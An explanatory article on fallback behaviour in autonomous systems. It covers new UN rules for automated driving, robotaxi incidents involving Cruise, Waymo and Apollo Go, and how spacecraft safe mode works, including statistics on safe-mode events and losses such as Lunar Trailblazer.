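The rules also do not settle where a car may stop. The proposed guidance expects the car to be at a complete standstill with its parking brake on, but the rules do not prescribe an end state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records SAE's April 2026 comment that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location or require manufacturers to report a stop in one. If that remains so, regulators may receive no report of the kind of stop Smith worries about.

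### The rules in late 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. It adopted two nearly identical versions because countries belong to two different treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for this.

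The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object.

The new Regulation 185 depends less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than Regulation 157 does, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must instead run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars on the road, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. This suits cars that drive in cities, where no single waiting time or braking limit would fit every situation. It also leaves more to the judgement of the authority that assesses the safety case.

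The United States voted for the 1998 version, but the vote did not make it US law. The federal road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that after the vote, each country begins its own process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that cannot adopt it must explain why in writing.

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the UN vote but objected to parts of the draft on these grounds. For example, the draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human but doesn't define how to measure this. The Alliance also questioned a rule that a car must stay in place after a collision until a road safety agent directs it to move, because help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the country.

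China is turning the global rules into a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will contain more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that in June the standard had been drafted and was going through approval.

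### A learned driver beside a conventional one

NVIDIA sells driving software, first used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, that resembles the Simplex architecture. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the design in a January 2026 speech. An end-to-end neural network normally drives the car, turning camera images directly into a driving path. A conventional program with separate stages for perception and planning runs alongside it. A third component evaluates the situation and switches control to the conventional program when its confidence in the network is low.

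These three parts correspond to the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module, but the decision module in a Simplex design checks whether the car could leave the recoverable set, while Huang described a judgement about confidence. The conventional program is also far more complicated than one that can only brake. It has to drive through the same streets as the network, so engineers can't verify it with a stopping-distance formula and a test track.

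NVIDIA sells the CLA's version as "Level 2++", but the plus signs are marketing and do not appear in J3016. The car is at level 2, so the driver must watch the road and step in if both programs make a mistake. NVIDIA describes the same architecture as a path to level 4, where the car could not rely on a driver to step in.

The company claims that combining conventional perception with end-to-end models makes the design safer. Its product description doesn't say how often the conventional program takes over or how often a takeover prevents a crash. It also doesn't specify which sensors and processors the two programs share, and a fault in a shared part could disable both. Euro NCAP, an independent crash-test organisation, gave the CLA five stars in 2025, but its tests cover crash protection and driver assistance in set scenarios, not whether the car switches between its two driving programs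 at the right time.

### A second computer in a robotaxi

According to Waymo's safety report, its driverless cars have a second computer that always runs in the background and is designed to bring the car to a safe stop if the main computer fails. The car also has backup steering and power, and two braking systems, either of which can stop it alone. The car may pull over or stop where it is, depending on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure.

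This arrangement provides much of the separation that Bak and colleagues sought when they moved the baseline controller to its own hardware. However, a second computer that waits for the first to fail would not react if the first kept running but produced a bad plan. For that case, Waymo describes a separate collision avoidance system that monitors the road immediately ahead and behind and can slow or stop the car if the main system misses something. The report is Waymo's own account and gives no failure rate for any of these backups.

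Neither backup helps a car that has no fault and faces no obstacle, but whose software can't determine how to proceed. At a traffic light that is out, for example, such a car can stay safely stopped until its battery is empty.

### Checking the whole trip

A fallback system that checks only for collisions will accept commands that ruin the trip. A planner might skip a stop where a passenger is waiting, enter a closed area, or choose a detour that uses up the remaining fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* therefore has the decision module also check that the car can still complete its trip. Before the car carries out a command, the module predicts the next few steps and runs the safety and trip checks. If either fails, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

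The researchers deliberately introduced such planning faults in a motorway simulator, with 108 runs per method. Without any protection, the car completed its trip in 44% of runs. A conventional Simplex design also achieved 44%, because it detected none of the faults. A monitor that checked only the present moment detected many of them but usually acted too late, so the rate was still 44%. The new method reached 73%. In a smaller test with a learned planner, success rose from 28% to 75%.

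The simulator is simple, and the researchers chose faults that a collision check cannot detect, so the conventional design was likely to fail. The new method's failures are more informative. In all 30 failed runs that the researchers analysed, the fallback had already taken over but did not prevent the failure. In 24 of these runs, the car also broke a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to other vehicles. Traffic was dense in 21 of them, which left few options for a controller that could only slow down and keep its lane.

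## Robotaxi incidents in which the fallback failed

A fallback that can do more than slow down in its lane can also choose the wrong manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then began to pull over and dragged her along the street.

### A Cruise car that moved when it should have stayed

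Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the crash with California's public utilities regulator. The engineering firm Exponent had reconstructed the crash itself, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel had examined how the company dealt with regulators afterwards. According to Exponent, the crash unfolded as follows:

1. About 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). She had crossed against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane.
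2. With 0.78 seconds left, she landed in the Cruise car's lane.
3. With 0.25 seconds left, the car detected something in its path and sent commands to brake and steer. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph (30 km/h) when it hit her, and its left front wheel ran over her.
4. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath.
5. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).
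6. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched her if it had sent a braking command as soon as she landed in its lane, although a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. The fallback affected the outcome only after the car had first stopped.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision by estimating what the car had hit and on which side. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, the car was supposed to move out of traffic and stop in the outermost lane.

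To determine which side of the car had been hit, the software used the last tracked positions of objects around the car. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car could still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on its map, so the software looked for another place to stop.

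The software also could no longer identify the object, but this did not affect its choice, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles as a person. The car drove on because the software had the wrong location for the object it was treating as a person.

Wan and colleagues' rule of allowing only actions that are safe in every possible state would have kept the car still, because the pedestrian could have been underneath it. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) similarly argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under it, and that a brief wait for a remote assistant is worth the disruption to traffic. Cruise's assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that earlier public criticism of Cruise cars for stopping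 and blocking streets encouraged the company to make them clear the lane quickly.

A different check ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. After 5.8 seconds, the software treated this mismatch as a fault. It responded to this kind of fault with gradual braking, so the car took another three seconds to stop. Without this check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). The check could limit the harm, even though no part of the software recognised a trapped person, because the wheel sensors didn't share the lidar's blind spot.

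Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so a backup computer that takes over only when the main one breaks down would not have helped.

### The recall and the loss of Cruise's permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of not disclosing the second movement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on the day after the crash. In those meetings, staff tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it, and a poor internet connection probably kept several officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm found no evidence that Cruise set out to mislead the regulators.

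In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The company's filing, quoted in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), describes the defect as a car pulling over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary". This could happen if the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October.

That statement covers only one crash. Regulators would also need to know how often the new software leaves a car standing in traffic after a harmless bump, and how often it still misidentifies which side of the car was hit. Real collisions would have provided little evidence on either question. NHTSA examined 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, and 1,113 of them involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. A developer has to test the software's response to a collision with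 staged and simulated crashes, and has to anticipate cases such as a person under the car. Cruise had ended its operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

### Waymo cars that waited for an answer

A car can avoid Cruise's mistake by asking a person before it moves, but only if somebody answers soon. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars also occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

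For the first few hours, the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., according to Waymo's filing with the state regulator, requests for confirmation began to arrive much faster than usual. The assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

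The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. Ordinary operation could not have revealed the weakness. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars send about eight requests a minute and the assistants can answer 40. If the cars send requests independently, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once a week, and more than 40 practically never. A manager looking at those records would conclude that the company had more assistants than it needed. In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because every car faces the same problem at the same time.

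The effects on emergency services are harder to measure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", and withheld its counts of stalled cars as trade secrets. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator of three events that directly affected the fire department's response.

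More figures came out at a city hearing in March 2026. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and one ambulance was 40 minutes late. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure may count stalls rather than cars, since one car can stall several times.

Waymo has a telephone line for police and fire crews who need one of its cars moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times during the blackout, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the hotline delays to the same surge in requests that delayed the assistants who could have got the cars moving. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

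Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. The company could have suspended its service earlier or had more assistants ready, but the cars' software also determined where they waited. If a car had pulled over before asking for confirmation, its request would have joined the same queue, but the car would not have blocked the junction.

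Waymo responded with a software update that tells its cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests for human checks should shorten the queues, but it also means that humans check fewer of the cars' decisions. The update helps a car only if the information reaches it, and an earthquake could damage the mobile network as well as the power supply. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should make companies prove that their cars would handle an earthquake properly.

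### The Apollo Go outage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan and could not continue. In San Francisco, by contrast, the cars themselves were working and most kept moving for hours.

The police have confirmed only basic facts about the outage. They began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a statement reported by Reuters (2026), they attributed the outage to a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation. They said that passengers had left the cars safely and that nobody was hurt. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, not from the police statement. According to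 Reuters, the officer also said that passengers could open the doors but that some hesitated to get out.

Press reports describe a more dangerous evening than the police did. Internet Info Agency (2026) writes that cars stopped in the main lanes of an expressway, some for more than half an hour, and that other vehicles rear-ended them. Passengers complained that the app still showed their trips as normal and that they could not reach customer service. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites videos circulating online as the source for the rear-end collisions, while The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) mentions a single clip that "appeared to show" a collision. The police said that nobody was injured but did not rule out crashes, so these reports are consistent with their account. The number of crashes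 remains uncertain.

The cause is also uncertain. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service blamed "network abnormalities" and that Baidu had not yet given an official explanation. Experts in the Internet Info Agency report thought the cars had probably lost their communication link. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), an article for investors, states as fact that a cloud system failed. None of these explanations is an official finding.

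What was wrong with the fallback depends on the cause. If the cars lost only their connection, their brakes, steering and sensors still worked and they could have pulled over, so the mistake was designing a fallback that stops in the lane when the connection fails. If a fault disabled the driving software in every car, the cars may have been unable to pull over, and the mistake was that one fault could reach the whole fleet. The Next Web describes stranded cars with their hazard lights blinking, which suggests that at least some of them made a programmed stop, but confirming this would require their onboard logs.

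Miller reports that on 29 April 2026 China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving, and presents this as a response to the Wuhan outage. The halt affects larger fleets, new pilot programmes and city-level robotaxi services. It limits how many more cars a future fault could stop but does not change what existing cars do when they lose their connection.

### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

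Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for a single car that can't continue, provided that a recovery crew is free, a remote assistant will answer and traffic can flow round the car. When a fault stops the whole fleet, none of these conditions can be assumed.

Suppose 100 robotaxis stop in traffic lanes on 100 different days, and a crew clears each one in half an hour. The cars block lanes for a total of 50 hours. Now suppose they all stop at once and the city has ten crews. The crews clear ten cars every half hour, so the last ten wait five hours, and the total rises to 275 hours. If the risk of being hit is the same in every hour, the simultaneous stops lead to 5.5 times as many collisions. The real increase could be larger, because the crews have to drive through the traffic jams the cars caused.

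Robotaxi companies therefore have to consider common-cause failures across the fleet as well as inside each car. They can install new software on a few cars at a time, so that an error doesn't reach all of them at once. They can also give each car a way to leave the traffic lane without the network or a remote assistant. Engineers could test this with fault injection, by cutting the connection to a group of test cars on a closed road and recording where they stop.

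Whether a stopped robotaxi should move ought to depend on why it stopped. After a collision, it should stay where it is until somebody has checked the surroundings. If it has only lost its connection or is unsure about a traffic light, and its sensors show a clear path to the kerb, it should get out of the way first. A rule that every car must clear its lane within a minute would have helped San Francisco's fire department in December 2025, but it would have made the 2023 Cruise crash more likely.

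### Whether driving on would have been worse

Video can show a blocked street but not a crash that a stop prevented. A defender of the companies can therefore argue that the cars were right to stop, and that critics count only the harm from stopping.

In the Waymo case, the argument has some force. A junction without working traffic lights is dangerous for human drivers too, and police officers were directing traffic at some of them. The best evidence would be how often the assistants rejected the cars' proposals. If the cars sent 1,500 requests and assistants rejected one in 1,000, the checks would have prevented one or two bad crossings, which hardly justifies blocking junctions all evening. If assistants rejected one in 20, the checks would have prevented 75, and Waymo's more decisive software could be a change for the worse.

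The 7,000 crossings do not establish how safely the cars cross dark junctions on their own. Waymo does not report how many of the crossings an assistant had approved, or whether any led to a collision. Even if none had led to a collision and no assistant had helped, engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that a car crashes at fewer than one in about 2,300 dark junctions, a number that a large fleet could cross in a few hours.

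Whether each car in Wuhan should have stopped in its lane or driven on depends on what still worked in it. A car that has lost its sensors should not keep driving on an expressway, even for a few hundred metres, but one that has lost only its connection should probably continue at least to the next shoulder or exit. Investigators could test both responses in a simulator by replaying each car's onboard logs with the traffic it recorded. They would also need to know how long each car stood in its lane and have a complete count of the vehicles that hit the stopped cars.

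The defence is weakest for Cruise, because the choice there was between moving at once and waiting briefly for an assistant. If another vehicle would hit a car standing in a city lane once every 100 hours, a 30-second wait carries a risk of one in 12,000. Assuming both kinds of accident are equally harmful, pulling over immediately makes sense only when the chance of injuring somebody by moving is smaller than that. Software that can no longer locate a person the car has just hit cannot establish that the chance is so small. Exponent reached the same judgement about human drivers, finding that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

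## How spacecraft safe mode works and how often it is used

A recovery crew can reach a stopped robotaxi but not a spacecraft at Saturn, and engineers may learn of a fault only after it has destroyed the craft. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* (JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory), gives an example from Cassini, which orbited Saturn for 13 years. Cassini opened a valve to raise the pressure in its fuel tanks. If the valve had failed to close, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first measurement reached Earth, because signals from Saturn take well over an hour to arrive.

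Cost is another reason for automatic protection. The large antennas for tracking distant spacecraft are expensive to use, and so is a team that watches the data day and night. The simulations in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, by Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, assume that a craft flying to Mars has one four-hour contact with Earth every three days. If a fault occurred just after a contact, nobody on Earth would know for almost three days.

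Spacecraft carry **fault protection**, a set of onboard monitors and automatic responses. Morgan recommends automating only the responses that engineers on Earth could not make in time. The engineers handle all other faults, and in every case they diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

### What happens when a spacecraft enters safe mode

The most general response is **safe mode**, which is the spacecraft's baseline controller. According to Pujari and colleagues, a craft in safe mode has to meet three conditions:

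- Its power is positive, which means that its solar panels or generators supply at least as much as it uses.
- Its temperature is stable, so that its electronics keep working and its fuel does not freeze.
- It can receive commands from Earth.

A typical entry on a solar-powered spacecraft goes as follows:

1. A monitor finds a measurement beyond its threshold. Many monitors respond only after several such readings in a row.
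2. Fault protection stops the running sequence, the stored list of timed commands that carries out the mission. Otherwise the next command might switch an instrument back on or turn the craft away from the Sun.
3. It sheds loads, which means that it switches off the instruments and other non-essential equipment.
4. The craft looks for the Sun with simple light sensors, turning slowly if none of them detects it.
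5. It points its solar panels at the Sun and an antenna towards Earth, and changes to a slower data rate.
6. It reports its condition and waits for commands.

The slow data rate makes a weak signal easier to receive, but it also slows the diagnosis. JPL's *Galileo Unexpectedly in Safing Mode* reports that the Jupiter orbiter Galileo reduced its rate from 40 to 10 bits per second. At that rate, a report of 1,000 characters takes over 13 minutes to send.

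The Air Force Safety Center's *Self Aid in Space* advises that a satellite in safe mode should not switch anything on or attempt a recovery until ground controllers tell it to. The article acknowledges that this is controversial, because some satellites can diagnose and fix minor problems themselves. The main argument for waiting is that engineers need the craft in a known, unchanging state to work out what went wrong. The article's other rule, never to switch off the command receiver, is much less disputed.

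### Simple sensors, simple antennas and thrusters

Safe mode has to work when the craft may not know which way it is pointing, so designers rely on equipment that needs little information. Cassini's main antenna, a 4-metre dish, sent signals in a beam less than 1 degree wide, so the craft had to know the direction of Earth precisely to use it. In safe mode, Cassini pointed the dish at the Sun and switched to a low-gain antenna, which covers a much wider angle at a lower data rate. This worked because Earth, seen from Saturn, is always within 7 degrees of the Sun, so a craft that could find the Sun also knew roughly where Earth was. Seen from Mars, Earth can be up to 47 degrees from the Sun, so a Mars orbiter needs either a very broad antenna beam or a better estimate of its own orientation.

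Spare sensors of the same type may not provide that information. The Mars orbiter MAVEN carried two inertial measurement units, which the computer uses to work out how the craft is oriented. CosmoQuest's *Another Mars Spacecraft Survives Safe Mode* (2022) reports that in February 2022 the computer couldn't get data from either unit. MAVEN went into safe mode, and its problems lasted until May.

Designers also choose how a craft in safe mode turns. Reaction wheels, which turn the craft one way by spinning the other way, run on electricity. Thrusters have fewer moving parts and push harder, but use up fuel. This difference became important for Mars Odyssey, which has orbited Mars since 2001 and needs three of its four wheels. One failed more than a decade ago, and a second stopped between 4 and 6 November 2026, according to Discover Magazine's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious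 Issue With the Perseverance*. UA.News' *NASA suspends scientific operations of two Mars missions*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says that Odyssey had enough fuel to last at least until the end of 2028 with minimal use, but might exhaust it in one to two months if it has to rely on thrusters. Thrusters can therefore keep a craft safe for days or weeks while engineers look for a remedy, but are a poor permanent replacement for wheels.

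### Layers of response

Designers let each part of a spacecraft handle the faults it can correct alone, and reserve system-wide responses such as safe mode for faults that affect other parts, because a craft that entered safe mode for every fault would do little science. According to *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019), an article in the Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest, engineers prepare these decisions by listing the ways each component could fail, tracing the effects on the craft and the mission, and giving each failure a severity level.

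A loss of power needs its own layer, because the main computer cannot start safe mode if it has no electricity. Cassini ran on three generators that turned the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. Morgan explains what would have happened if one of them had short-circuited:

1. The power system detects the low voltage without help from the main computer.
2. It isolates all three generators, sheds the non-essential loads and restores the voltage.
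3. It switches the essential equipment back on, including the main computer, and leaves a record of the event.
4. The computer reads the record, reconnects the two working generators and starts safe mode.

Another layer replaces faulty equipment with a spare. The radio that NASA's Perseverance rover uses to send data to Mars orbiters also sends a regular heartbeat signal to the rover's computer. On 30 October 2026, the computer missed 25 heartbeats in a row over about 100 seconds, so it switched to the backup radio and put the rover in safe mode. Engineers then found that the backup was transmitting at only about half its normal power, Discover Magazine reports. They stopped using both radios while they investigated, and the rover communicated directly with Earth at a much lower rate. Rabie (2026), in *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time*, reports that the rover's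 trouble and the Mars Odyssey orbiter's were unrelated.

The rover's automatic response worked as designed, although the spare radio was faulty too. The rover's third way to communicate mattered because it did not depend on either radio.

### When no commands arrive

A broken receiver may produce no error message, and engineers can't tell the spacecraft to switch to its spare receiver because the command won't get through. Spacecraft therefore carry a **command-loss timer**, which counts down from a preset value, usually several days, and resets whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, fault protection responds as if the spacecraft can no longer receive commands from Earth.

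Cassini would then have entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it would have replaced parts of its radio system one group at a time, changed antennas and repointed itself, pausing five to seven hours after each change. It would then have switched to its other main computer and repeated the sequence. The pauses would have given engineers time to try each arrangement, since a command would take over an hour to arrive.

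The timer cannot distinguish a broken receiver from a fault in an antenna on Earth. A short setting would make the craft change equipment needlessly whenever contact was interrupted, but a long one would delay the return of contact if the receiver had broken.

The command-loss response repeats until it succeeds, but Morgan writes that all other responses must have a limit. Suppose a temperature sensor fails and always reads too high. If every high reading triggered a computer restart, the restarts would never end, and the craft would not stay on long enough to receive help. Such responses therefore disable themselves after their last step.

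The limit on restarts works only if the count of past restarts survives each new one. A counter in ordinary memory would reset to zero, so the count belongs in permanent memory, which keeps its contents without power. Settings such as which radio is in use and which parts have failed belong there too. Otherwise a restarted computer might switch back to the radio that caused the trouble. Permanent memory also preserves mistakes, so engineers have to check these settings as carefully as the program that uses them.

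### When entering safe mode would lose the mission

A spacecraft arriving at a planet normally moves too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it, so it has to fire its engine near its closest approach to slow down. If it enters safe mode halfway through the burn, it will fly past the planet and may never be able to return. The mission will then have failed even if the spacecraft has plenty of power, a stable temperature and a working receiver.

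Safe mode can't protect a spacecraft during a landing, because a craft that switches off its equipment and waits for instructions will hit the ground. A descent through the atmosphere of Mars takes about seven minutes. When Mars is at its average distance from Earth, a distress signal sent at the start of the descent would arrive more than five minutes after the craft had landed or crashed.

Under Morgan's rule for such critical events, completing the event takes priority over the safety of the craft. Fault protection ordinarily cancels a sequence if the fault and the sequence could interfere, and leaves engineers to start another. A critical sequence instead pauses until the fault response is complete, then continues. The response might be to switch to a backup computer and resume the engine burn. Engineers can also switch off, beforehand, any monitors and responses that do not suit the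 event.

Whether a spacecraft should enter safe mode during its orbit-insertion burn depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a monitor detects a fault during the burn, and that only one in ten such faults would destroy the craft if it carried on. Entering safe mode would lose the mission in 1% of arrivals, while carrying on would lose it in 0.1%. A day later, with the craft in orbit, stopping would do little damage, so safe mode is the better response again.

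BepiColombo, the European and Japanese space agencies' mission to Mercury, had to brake in this way on 21 November 2026. CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey* reports that the burn should have lasted about 37 minutes but achieved only about 77% of the planned manoeuvre. The craft was out of contact at the time, as planned, and engineers found it in safe mode when the signal returned. They confirmed six hours after the manoeuvre began that Mercury's gravity had captured it. They traced the interruption to a fault in the software that controls the craft's orientation and thrusters, and were still investigating.

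BepiColombo's trajectory probably gave it some of its margin. According to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*, it approached more slowly than planetary missions usually do, using a technique that only some lunar spacecraft had used before. A slower arrival leaves less speed to remove. Mission designers can therefore reduce the danger from interrupted burns through their choice of route, as well as by preventing interruptions.

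Flying past a planet is not always critical in this sense. The Jupiter orbiter Juno entered safe mode on 9 October 2013 while flying past Earth, and left it two days later. Astronomy's *Juno spacecraft resumes full flight operations on its way to Jupiter* reports that safe mode did not affect its trajectory. Juno did not need its engine for the flyby because Earth's gravity accelerated it.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

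The best data cover 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Imken and colleagues at JPL collected the data, and Pujari and colleagues analysed them further. They sorted the causes into environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown. For example, an operations error in the timing of a list of commands put New Horizons in safe mode ten days before it reached Pluto in 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

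JPL does not generally require fault protection to guard against design errors or operator mistakes, according to Morgan. Safe mode often catches them anyway, because its monitors respond to symptoms such as low voltage, whatever the cause.

Not every record was complete. Pujari and Lightsey (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, had about 180 usable intervals between events and about 120 usable recovery times. The researchers described both with a Weibull distribution, a curve that reliability engineers often use for failures. It gives the probability that an event has not yet happened after a time *t*:

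*R*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/θ)^β)

The scale θ is the time by which 63% of events have happened. The shape β determines whether the event becomes more or less likely as time passes. The table gives the fitted values and the median calculated from them.

| Quantity | Shape β | Scale θ | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between safe-mode events | 0.867 | 227.9 days | 245 days | 149 days |
| Recovery time | 1.144 | 59.0 hours | 56 hours | 43 hours |

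On average, a spacecraft enters safe mode about every eight months and takes a little over two days to recover, so it spends about 1% of its time recovering. The chance that it enters safe mode within 200 days is 59%.

Because β is below 1 for the intervals, the risk of another event falls with time since the last one. The fitted chance of another event on a given day is 0.58% ten days after an event and 0.35% after 400 days. Some faults may return soon after a recovery. The same pattern would also appear if each spacecraft had a constant risk but some had a higher risk than others, because the higher-risk spacecraft would contribute most of the short intervals. Missions do differ widely. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reports that Cassini entered safe mode only twice in its first six years at Saturn. At the average rate, it would have done so about nine times.

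A mixture of two Weibull curves fits recovery times better than a single curve. About 95% of recoveries follow a curve with a shape of 1.29 and a scale of 51.6 hours. The other 5% follow one with a shape of 15.6 and a scale of 220.7 hours, so nearly all of them take around nine days. The single curve underestimates the chance that a recovery takes more than a week, giving 3.7% compared with the mixture's 6%.

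According to Pujari and Lightsey, the recorded recovery times are usually too long. The intervals between events are probably too short, because the analysis does not account for the time between a spacecraft's last event and the end of its record.

### What an interruption costs

Planners have to allow for more than the average of 1%, because some missions may be less lucky. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed six-year Mars orbiter a million times with each of three statistical models, and included the delay before the next contact with Earth. To be 99.7% sure of reserving enough time, planners would have to allow for 82 to 85 days out of action, or nearly 4% of the mission.

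For craft with electric engines, the timing matters as much as the total. These engines use little propellant but push very weakly, so they may have to run for months. Safe mode switches them off, and the craft drifts off its planned path. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) applies the fitted curves to a one-year flight to Venus with the engine running throughout. On that flight, one interruption is the most likely number, and two are more likely than none. A missed period of thrust can even end a mission, depending on how much time and fuel remain (*Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories*, 2024).

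Planners usually allow for lost thrust by scheduling periods with the engine off, which the craft can use to catch up. Shrivastava and Oguri (2026), in *MASTO*, criticise this approach because it gives no guarantee and usually allows for only one interruption. Their method plans a trajectory for a craft that can switch at random between working and failed states, and limits the probability of breaking the mission's constraints. They demonstrated it on two simulated transfers between orbits in the Earth–Moon system.

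### Juno's two entries in one morning

All of these estimates leave out cascading events, in which one safe-mode entry leads to another. A second entry can follow the first within two hours. According to JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, during its 71st close pass of Jupiter, first about an hour before its closest approach and again 45 minutes after it. Both times, according to SatNews (2025), Juno restarted its computer, switched off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the pass.

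Early evidence suggested that both events happened as Juno flew through Jupiter's most intense radiation belts. A restart can clear a computer error caused by radiation, but it doesn't remove the radiation, so another error can soon follow. Juno lost scientific observations but recovered fully, as it had after its other two safe-mode entries at Jupiter, in 2016 and 2022.

The fitted curve gives a chance of about one in 1,000 that a second safe-mode entry will occur within an hour and three-quarters. It treats the intervals as independent, which is a poor assumption when the cause of the first event is still present. A group of events can also extend over months. JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again* describes the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's fourth entry of 2009, on 26 August. The orbiter's computer restarted by itself that day, as it had in February and June, and in early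 August the orbiter had switched to its backup computer. Engineers were still looking for the cause.

The omission also hides how well safe mode copes with repeated faults. To keep responses simple and predictable, JPL's designers generally assume that faults occur one at a time and that each response finishes before the next fault. A cascade of faults can break this assumption when the craft's reserves are lowest. Suppose its battery lasts three hours without sunlight, and each entry into safe mode leaves its solar panels turned away from the Sun for an hour. The battery could recharge between four entries spread over four years, but four in quick succession would drain it before the last response was complete.

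## Spacecraft lost or nearly lost in safe mode

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA spacecraft sent to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and ran out of battery power the next day, following a cascade of faults and resets. Its safe mode should have turned its solar arrays towards the Sun but turned them away instead.

NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 50 people, attributes the loss to many incorrect fault responses combined with the error in the arrays' direction. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) led the mission and JPL managed it. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) puts the cost at $72 million.

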